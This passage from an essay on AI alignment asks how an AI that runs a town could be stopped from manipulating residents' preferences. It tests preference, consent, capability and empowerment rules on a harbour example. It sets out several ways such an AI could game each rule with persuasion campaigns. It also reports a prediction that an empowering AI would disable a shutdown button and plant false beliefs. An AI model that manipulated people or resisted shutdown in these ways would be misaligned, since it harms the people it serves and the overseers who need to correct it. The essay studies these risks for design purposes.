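This rule gives the right result in both parts of the harbour example. Without the AI there would have been no campaign, so the residents would still be in θ₀ and the offices fail. The AI does nothing to make the residents prefer the park, so they would have come to prefer it without the AI too, and the park passes by 10 to 2.

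It is hard to define what "without the AI" means. In Carroll and colleagues' model, the AI has an action called doing nothing. But if an AI has run a town's planning office for ten years, its absence might mean an empty office, a team of human planners or a rival company's AI. If a human developer would otherwise have run the same campaign, the residents would have reached θ₁ anyway, and the rule permits the offices. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend more caution wherever inaction is hard to define. Evidence of what people would have preferred without the AI also gets worse with time, because fewer people it hasn't influenced remain for comparison.

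The rule also disregards beneficial influence. Suppose the AI discovers that mud in the harbour is poisoning swimmers and tells the residents, who then prefer a park for that reason. They would never have found out without the AI, so the rule still uses the preferences they had before they knew about the poisoning to evaluate the park.

Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter objective that requires the AI to leave the whole course of people's preferences as it would have been without the AI's influence. In most of their examples, the AI can meet this objective only by doing nothing. The milder objective still permits some harmful influence. For example, Derek wants to be a poet whether or not he has an AI assistant, so the milder objective allows the AI to push him into a life he will hate.

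### Weighting past, present and future selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group of selves who exist at different times and may value different things. Whichever self is making a decision makes it on behalf of the whole group. Pettigrew calls the value that one self puts on an outcome its local utility. The decision should depend on global utility, which is a weighted average over the selves that exist in that outcome:

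global utility of x = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + …, where the weights add up to 1

In his later paper on nudging, he applies this to two people deciding whether to adopt. One is the Unhappy Parent. The other is the Happy Parent, who prefers a child-free life now but would love being a parent.

| Case | When | Child-free life | Parenthood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent | Before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent | After adopting | 4 | 128 |
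| Unhappy Parent | Before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent | After adopting | 8 | 12 |

Suppose the present self gets a weight of 3/4 and the future self 1/4. For the Happy Parent, adopting scores (3/4 × 8) + (1/4 × 128) = 38, while staying child-free scores 12, because their values would then never change. For the Unhappy Parent, adopting scores (3/4 × 128) + (1/4 × 12) = 99, while staying child-free scores 120. Pettigrew counts a nudge as legitimate if global utilities favour it both before and after, so the government may nudge the Happy Parent to adopt but not the Unhappy Parent.

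With the same weights, the campaign in the harbour town fails if the residents judge the whole plan before it starts. Getting the offices scores (3/4 × 4) + (1/4 × 10) = 5.5, while keeping the harbour, with no campaign, scores 10. But if the AI runs the campaign first and applies the rule only when it is ready to build, θ₁ is the present self, with a weight of 3/4, and θ₀ is the past self. The offices then score (1/4 × 4) + (3/4 × 10) = 8.5 and the harbour scores (1/4 × 10) + (3/4 × 3) = 4.75, so the offices pass.

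The park also passes once the residents have changed their minds, by 8.5 to 4. It would fail only if past selves had more than 4/7 of the weight, or about 0.57. After a campaign, the offices fail if past selves have more than 7/13 of the weight, or about 0.54. These thresholds are too close for adjusting the weights to be a practical way to approve the park and reject the offices. The average depends on how strongly each self wants an outcome, not on how that self came to want it.

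An AI could also create later selves whose desires are strong enough to outweigh those of the earlier selves. If the campaign made the residents value the offices at 28 instead of 10, the whole plan would score (3/4 × 4) + (1/4 × 28) = 10, matching the harbour's score even when the residents judged the plan in advance. A long future makes this easier. If residents with ten years behind them and forty ahead gave every year equal weight, the later selves would have 4/5 of the total weight, and the campaign would only have to raise the offices' value to 11.5.

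Pettigrew's account offers some protection against this. People normally have to give each of their selves some weight, but they may give none to a self whose values are morally abhorrent and little to one whose values seem alien to them. The residents could therefore discount the office enthusiasts they would become. But many people have never set such weights, and Pettigrew thinks a government may nudge them only if it has strong evidence that they would have chosen weights that favoured the nudge. Otherwise it would be shaping its citizens' aims, which he compares to party propaganda in schools. He extends the objection to other actors with great power over people's lives, which would include an AI that runs a town.

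The objection doesn't protect people who have already set their weights, as the Happy Parent has. An AI could look for residents whose weights would let a strong new desire override their earlier preferences. The designer could ignore the preferences of any self that the AI created, but would then have to work out what the residents would have wanted without the AI.

Tomašev and colleagues model a personal AI assistant that combines past and present values more simply, by keeping a running average. At each step, the assistant moves its record M of the user's values part of the way towards the user's present values V:

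new M = (1 − λ)M + λV

Suppose the harbour AI judged outcomes by such a record, with λ = 0.1 and one update a year. After a sudden change of mind, the old values would still make up 90% of the record after one year and 53% after six. The park would pass in the sixth year, and so would the offices if the campaign's effect lasted that long. The average therefore imposes a waiting period, which would filter out persuasion that fades within months, as most of the effect did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, but would also make the residents wait six years for their park. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that such an assistant can pull its users back towards the values in its record, so that individuals and groups fail to adapt when circumstances change.

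### Consent in advance

Another rule would let the AI rely on a changed preference only if the AI had no part in the change or the person agreed to the change beforehand. The residents would presumably refuse the campaign because they can see that it ends with the loss of the harbour, so their later preference for the offices wouldn't count. Their change of mind about the park would count because the AI didn't cause it.

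This rule allows influence that people want, which the comparison with a world without the AI does not. Pettigrew describes a man, Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to care a little more for frivolity. He expects that he will if he spends more time with his friend Gail. With his agreement, an AI companion could have the same influence on him.

People can also use advance instructions to prevent a change of mind from taking effect. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) gives the example of wanting to spend five minutes on social media but knowing that he will want thirty once he logs on. Afterwards he will wish he had stopped at five. An app that logs him off after five minutes seems reasonable, because his earlier and later selves both prefer that limit. Alice's instruction to refuse her requests for unhealthy food may well be similar.

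Some preference changes last. In Pettigrew's book, Fernando can sign an irrevocable agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do this now, but knows that once he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children, and he will never be glad of the restriction. Pettigrew objects to theories of rational choice that hold people to whatever plan they once thought best, because nobody could then form a new preference and act on it. He sees no clear reason why "the dead hand of the past" should have so much control over later choices.

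In the harbour town, the outcome depends on what the residents write. If they tell the AI never to give up the harbour, that stops the campaign but also blocks the park. If they tell it to disregard only changes of mind that it caused, they can have the park, but somebody has to work out what caused each change. The AI also has a reason to influence what they write, so it should not be the one that asks them.

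Consent means less when people can't understand what they are agreeing to. Tomašev and colleagues cite Paul's argument, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), that some experiences change both what a person knows and who she is. A woman without children can't learn from reading or talking to parents what it would be like to love a particular child. She also can't judge that life by the values it would give her, so her consent to it is uninformed on the point that matters most.

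Asking her again later doesn't solve the problem because, as Paul and Sunstein objected, her approval then comes from the values that the experience gave her. Pettigrew adapts a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman to show that such approval can mislead. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. If she conceives now, she will love the child she has and be glad that she didn't wait, but that later approval is a bad reason to conceive now.

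Residents can visit an office district to learn what one is like, but they would find it much harder to judge a plan under which AI companions replaced most of their friendships. The AI could let them try the plan in stages and stop whenever they liked, but each stage might change the preferences they used to decide on the next.

### Legitimate ways of changing

Rules that only compare preferences can't distinguish a resident who was manipulated from one who learned something if both end up with the same ranking. Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) that some changes in values are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes or obstruct legitimate ones.

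Ammann judges whether a preference change is legitimate by how it comes about, whatever the person ends up valuing. She compares two people who come to love jazz. One suspects that he is missing something and keeps going to concerts with a friend until he enjoys them. The other joins a cult that uses drugs and coercive psychological techniques to make its members love jazz. She suggests that the cases differ in how far each person directed the change and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Someone who acquires the same taste from a recommender system falls in between, because nobody coerced her but she didn't set out to change.

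This makes the verdict on the campaign depend on how the AI runs it. Residents who can ignore the advertisements and hear the case for the harbour elsewhere have some control over their preferences. They have much less control if the AI also writes the local news and answers their questions about planning. The change of mind about the park is legitimate in either case, because the residents reached it themselves. An AI that tried to talk them out of it to protect its gain from another plan would be obstructing a legitimate change.

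An outside inspector could check part of this by testing whether residents can switch off the AI's messages, and whether those who do lose access to services they need. But people can only stop an influence they have noticed, and the AI-assisted writers in Bhat's interviews felt in full control. Ammann calls her account preliminary and doesn't specify who should judge particular cases. She expects people to disagree about them and settle them by deliberation, which an AI might also influence.

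### Kanwal and Tran's limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran's proposal, "constructive alignment", is more specific. They assume that AI systems will inevitably affect what people want, and propose five constraints on how people's preferences develop:

- **Inner coherence:** the total conflict between a person's layers of preference, such as short-term wants and lasting values, must stay below a limit.
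- **Reflective endorsement:** when the person looks back from her final preference state, her dissatisfaction with what happened must stay below a limit.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences must not move too far from where they would have been under some baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the factual errors behind her preferences must not be expected to grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the AI is of what she wants, the more it must keep her options open.

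Reflective endorsement would not stop the campaign, because the residents judge it by θ₁ and approve. Epistemic integrity rules out lies about flooding, but an AI could still publish only true reports of floods and say nothing about fishing income. Inner coherence leaves a similar gap, because if a fisherman's attachment to the harbour conflicts with his wish for an easier job, the AI can reduce the conflict by weakening either one.

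Bounded influence therefore has to do most of the work. If π is the AI's policy and π₀ the baseline policy, the gap at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

where E is the expected preference state and d is a measure of distance. The gap must never exceed a maximum, δ_max, and the sum of the gaps over time must stay within a budget, B.

Suppose d adds up the differences in how the residents value the four outcomes. The campaign lowers both harbours from 10 to 3 and raises the offices from 4 to 10, so d is 7 + 7 + 6 = 20, and a maximum below 20 stops it. A milder campaign that only lowered the existing harbour to 7 and raised the offices to 7 would have a d of just 3 + 3 = 6. Stopping it would require a maximum below 6, and an even lower one for residents who prefer the harbour only slightly.

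Using expected preferences creates a further loophole. Suppose the original campaign has a one in five chance of working and otherwise changes nothing. The expected gap is then 4, so a maximum of 5 permits the campaign. The AI's expected gain is (1/5 × 50) + (4/5 × 20) − 5 = 21, which is more than the 20 it gets from moving the harbour.

A large, brief change can also use up less of the budget than a small, lasting one. If the AI measures the gap monthly, a change of 20 that lasts one month uses up 20, while a change of 2 that lasts a year uses up 24. The brief change may still last long enough for a harbour to be demolished.

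The constraints allow the park. The residents would change their minds under the baseline too, so the change creates no gap, and a ranking test based on their present preferences then lets the AI build it. If the AI instead kept the residents in θ₀ when they would otherwise have moved to θ₂, the gap would be 25. Bounded influence thus discourages an AI from holding people's preferences in place as well as from changing them.

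Checking any of this requires estimating things nobody can observe directly. Kanwal and Tran expect an AI to infer people's preferences and beliefs from their behaviour, feedback and language, and calculating the gap also requires forecasting what would have happened under the baseline. An outside body could get better evidence by randomly choosing which residents the AI talks to and comparing their preferences with the other residents' preferences. This comparison would still underestimate the AI's influence if residents talked to one another.

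Kanwal and Tran leave the limits, the distance measure and the baseline open, and say that choosing them involves value judgements as well as facts. The baseline might be minimal intervention in one setting and a human tutor in another. They concede that a baseline of no intervention works badly for people whose existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They want stricter requirements for systems with more influence, but don't say who should set them. The AI's owner would be a poor choice, because a company that profits from the offices has a reason to set generous limits.

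### The rules compared

The table applies each rule to the harbour town, with the two simple readings first.

| Rule | Does it stop the campaign? | Does it allow the park? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reading | Yes | No |
| Tracking reading | No | Yes |
| Approval at both dates | Yes | No |
| Approval by every reachable state | Yes | No |
| Preferences without the AI | Yes, unless someone else would have run the same campaign | Yes |
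| Pettigrew's weighted selves | Only if residents judge the whole plan in advance and the new desires aren't too strong | Yes, if past selves have at most 4/7 of the weight |
| Consent in advance | Yes, if residents refuse it | Yes, unless they have bound themselves to keep the harbour |
| Ammann's legitimate change | Only if residents had too little control over how their preferences changed | Yes |
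| Kanwal and Tran's constraints | Only if the limit on influence is tight enough | Yes |

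## Protecting options as well as preferences

Each rule compared so far either chooses which of people's preferences count or limits how those preferences may change. A designer could also protect something that stays the same when people change their minds, such as what they own or what they are able to do.

### Resources instead of satisfaction

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1981) argues in *What Is Equality?* that a society that wants to treat people as equals should give them equal resources, not equal satisfaction. He imagines a wealthy father whose children include one who is blind, a playboy with expensive tastes, and a poet with humble needs. To satisfy them all equally, the father would have to leave the playboy a great deal and the poet very little. Dworkin thinks people should get more to make up for disadvantages such as blindness, but not because they have expensive tastes.

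The poet gets little because he is easy to please, which shows a risk in any constraint on satisfaction levels. An AI that owes people a certain level of satisfaction can meet that requirement with fewer resources by making them easier to please. If it owes them a certain amount of land or money instead, changing their tastes doesn't reduce what it owes.

But someone has to decide how much different resources are worth. Dworkin proposes an imaginary auction in which everyone has the same amount to spend. According to Pomona College's notes on his theory, the auction is meant to satisfy an "envy test", which an allocation passes if nobody prefers someone else's share. Both the prices and the envy depend on what people want. If the campaign in the harbour town made everyone lose interest in boats, moorings would sell for almost nothing, and an AI required to replace the harbour with something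 of equal value could do so cheaply. To prevent this, the designer would have to use prices from before the campaign or protect a physical quantity such as metres of quay.

### What people are able to do and be

In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) had already objected to using either satisfaction or goods as the measure, and introduced the capability approach. People differ in what they can do with the same goods. For example, two residents may both be able to afford a boat, but if one uses a wheelchair and the only way down to the water is a flight of steps, that resident still can't go sailing.

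*The Capability Approach* (Robeyns and Byskov, 2025) defines capabilities as what people can do or be if they choose, such as being well nourished, getting married or travelling. Functionings are the capabilities people have realised. In Sen's example, a person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the person fasting could have eaten. The approach also counts a deprivation even when people have come to accept it, which was one of Sen's and Nussbaum's reasons for adopting it.

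Unlike Sen, Martha Nussbaum fixed a list of the ten capabilities that matter most: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotional attachment; practical reason; affiliation with others; relations with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns explains that Nussbaum wants every government to guarantee its citizens a minimum level of each. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) quotes Nussbaum's criterion for the list, which is that these freedoms are "so central that their removal makes a life not worthy of human dignity".

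### A floor under the residents' options

A designer can combine this idea with a preference-level constraint by requiring an outcome to pass the ranking test and also to keep certain options above a minimum. If A_k(x) is how easily a resident who wanted option k could get it in outcome x, and m_k is the minimum, the extra condition is:

A_k(x) ≥ m_k for every option k on the list

The preference state θ doesn't appear in this condition, so persuading residents to want something else doesn't help the AI meet it.

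Suppose the list includes the use of a working harbour. The offices then fail the constraint even after the campaign has made the residents prefer them. As on the fixed reading, the park also fails, even if the residents have come to prefer it without prompting, and the AI does best to move the harbour without a campaign. This strict floor is a circumstances-level constraint that describes the harbour broadly enough to let the AI move it.

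A looser floor would require only that the town could have a harbour again within two years of deciding it wanted one. The AI could then build on the old waterfront if it kept the second site empty and set aside the money for a new harbour. Let r be what the AI gives up by doing this.

| Plan | AI's gain |
|---|---|
| Move the harbour | 20 |
| Run the campaign, build the offices and reserve the second site | 45 − r |
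| Build the park after an unprompted change of mind and reserve the second site | 30 − r |

The campaign is worth running if r is less than 25, and the park is worth building if r is less than 10, so no value of r both stops the campaign and makes the park worthwhile. If r is 15, the AI will campaign for offices and gain 30. It won't build the park, because it would gain only 15 from that, compared with 20 from moving the harbour.

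The looser floor still protects the residents, because the AI has to keep the second site available even if it changes their minds. If they go back to preferring a harbour, they can have one. That seems likely, given how much the effects of persuasion faded in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up. The AI could keep persuading them not to ask for one, but it would have to pay for each new campaign and still couldn't use the land. In a town with no second site, building the offices would violate the floor unless the AI could clear them and rebuild the harbour within the two years.

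### Counting the goals a person could reach

AI researchers have tried to measure people's options without listing them one by one. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, take Sen's approach as their inspiration and define a person's power as

I = log₂ Σ (C_g)^ζ, summed over all the goals g that she might have

Here C_g is the probability that she would reach goal g if she pursued it, discounted for delay. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which gives reliable options extra weight, and the paper suggests setting it to 2. Someone who is sure to reach whichever of k goals she chooses has log₂ k bits of power, so two such goals give her 1 bit and four give her 2.

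A resident of the harbour town might want to moor a boat, rent an office or spend her afternoons in a park. The table gives made-up values of C_g for each of these goals under four plans, with ζ = 2.

| Plan | Boat | Office | Park | Sum of squares | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour kept | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.58 |
| Offices, no site reserved | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.32 |
| Offices, second site reserved | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.89 | 0.92 |
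| Offices and a public garden, no site reserved | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

If her power may not fall below its present 0.58 bits, the AI can't build the offices unless it reserves the second site or offers her something else. Her power is the same whichever of the three goals she has now, so the AI gains nothing by changing her goal. But her power does depend on her beliefs, because C_g depends on how she would behave. If the AI falsely announced that the harbour had to close, she might sell her boat, and her chance of mooring one would fall.

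The last row shows a weakness of using a total. The garden more than makes up for the harbour in the total, although she can never moor a boat again. The ranking test would protect her for as long as she preferred the harbour, but an AI that ran the campaign and added a garden would pass both tests. Nussbaum avoids such trades by setting a separate minimum for each capability. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, likewise holds that gains elsewhere can't make up for falling below certain critical thresholds.

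Gains to some people could also hide losses to others. To combine individual scores, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over all the people affected

A larger ξ gives more weight to the people with the least power. With ξ = 1, if the AI cuts one person's power from 1 bit to 0, no gain to a single neighbour who also had 1 bit can make up for the loss, but large gains to two such neighbours can. In a town of ten thousand where everyone starts with 1 bit, ξ would have to be at least 13.3 to ensure that gains to all the others could not make up for one resident's loss of that bit.

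### Tests and predictions

Heitzig and Potham mention that an AI could pursue another goal as long as people's long-term power never fell below its starting level. They warn that the AI might have no plan that meets this condition, and they study AI systems that try to increase people's power instead.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) trained a simulated robot to do this in a small grid with one simulated human. The human's goal was to reach a green square behind a locked door, but the robot didn't know this. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that an AI can help someone without knowing what they want. But the robot had no way to influence the human's goals, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have done so if it could.

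Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied a related idea to a coding assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained it to complete only the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time, accepted its suggestions 31% more often, and deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. The study was small, and leaving someone room to decide how a program continues is much easier than preserving a town's options for decades.

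Helping one person can also reduce what others are able to do. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 400 randomly generated five-by-five grids, each with an assistant, a user and a bystander. It measured how strongly the bystander's actions affected what happened over the next three steps. Compared with an assistant that acted at random, the trained assistants reduced the bystander's influence in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the assistant's abilities and training. In one grid, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the assistant didn't move the box because doing so would not have helped the user.

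Yang and colleagues then trained the assistant to increase the combined influence of the user and the bystander. This increased the bystander's influence in 52% of the cases where the earlier assistant had reduced it, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. Protecting everyone's options may therefore mean helping the user less, and the researchers say they have no objective way to decide how much weight each person should get.

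In their theoretical work, Heitzig and Potham also predict some less welcome behaviour. An AI that increases people's power would usually let them pause it but would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because destroying it would end its help for good. It might also give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if those beliefs helped them coordinate and reach more goals. So an AI that protects people's options can still have a reason to manipulate them.

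### Choosing which options count

Nussbaum's list doesn't include harbours. An AI could demolish this one without affecting the residents' health, education or political rights. Only a more specific list would prevent that, and the designer would have to guess in advance what to put on it.

How each option is described also matters. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, Bernard Williams asked what constitutes a capability. If the protected option is sailing from this town, the AI has to keep a harbour possible, but if it is outdoor recreation, a park is enough. The formula for power has the same problem. If someone counts ten kinds of office job as ten separate goals, building the offices adds far more to a resident's score than losing the harbour takes away. Heitzig and Potham require the goals to cover every possible state of the world, but this leaves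 open how finely to divide the goals. They warn that a badly chosen set of goals could lead to "wishful thinking".

The residents could draw up the list of options themselves. But Robeyns's *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, on LibreTexts, points out that a group brought up to have low ambitions may leave out capabilities that it wrongly thinks are beyond its reach. An AI that influenced the residents before they drew up the list could lead them to make the same omissions.

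Khader wants the people affected to help settle such questions through discussion, and warns outsiders against three mistakes: blaming people's psychology for what is really a lack of opportunity, overlooking a trade-off someone made for good reasons, and failing to recognise a good life in an unfamiliar culture. An AI that reviewed the list could make all three. Alison Jaggar also criticises Nussbaum for paying too little attention to unequal power between people, and that inequality would be greater if the AI led the discussion.

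### Options that nobody uses

Every option on the list takes up something people could use for another purpose. If the second site has to stay empty, the town can't build homes or a school there, even if every resident would prefer them. A long list could bring back most of the rigidity that protecting preferences was meant to avoid. Some options exclude each other, since a town can't easily keep the same bay available for both a busy port and a nature reserve.

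A designer could let an option lapse if nobody used it for twenty years. But the AI would then gain from discouraging its use, for example by raising mooring fees or dropping sailing from the school timetable.

Keeping an option open may not protect anyone. Suppose the site remains empty for fifty years while the AI's schools and news services never mention boats. The residents could have a harbour if they asked, but it wouldn't occur to them to ask. Robeyns notes that people may have a capability but believe it isn't available to them or that they shouldn't use it, and that others may then mistake their not using it for a free choice. She cites Tania Burchardt's research on British people born in 1970, which found that among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did.

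Nussbaum's list provides a partial answer, because it also protects imagination, thought and the ability to form one's own idea of a good life. An AI that left residents unable to imagine a harbour would have damaged those capabilities even if it kept the site empty. But to detect the damage, someone would have to judge whether the residents had formed their views freely, and the difficulty of that judgement is why it is so hard to tell legitimate changes of preference from illegitimate ones. The empty site is most useful to residents whose old wishes return and to newcomers who already know what a harbour is.

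### The charge of paternalism

Nussbaum wants to protect people's ability to do things without requiring them to do those things. This is her reply to the possible criticism that a list of protected options tells people what is good for them. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) quotes her on whether people exercise such a freedom: "the choice is theirs". For example, a resident who hates boats would never have to board one, even if access to boats were protected. Sen's approach makes an exception for small children, who can't yet choose responsibly. For them, it may matter whether they actually get an education, not only whether they could.

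This reply doesn't help residents who want to exchange the option for something else. If they want homes on the second site, the floor makes them worse off by their own preferences for the sake of a harbour they don't want. The designer could let them give up the option by vote. But if the AI won that vote as part of the same campaign, it would no longer have to pay r, and its gain would return to 45.

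A designer might therefore let people give up options such as the harbour, but not the more general ones they need to reconsider their choices, such as education, a free press and control over their government. Nussbaum would probably agree with protecting the more general options. She wrote that a society that overrides political liberties has given its members "a merely animal level of satisfaction", however content they are. Under this rule, the residents could still lose their harbour to a campaign, but they would keep the means to find out what had happened and to vote for a new harbour.
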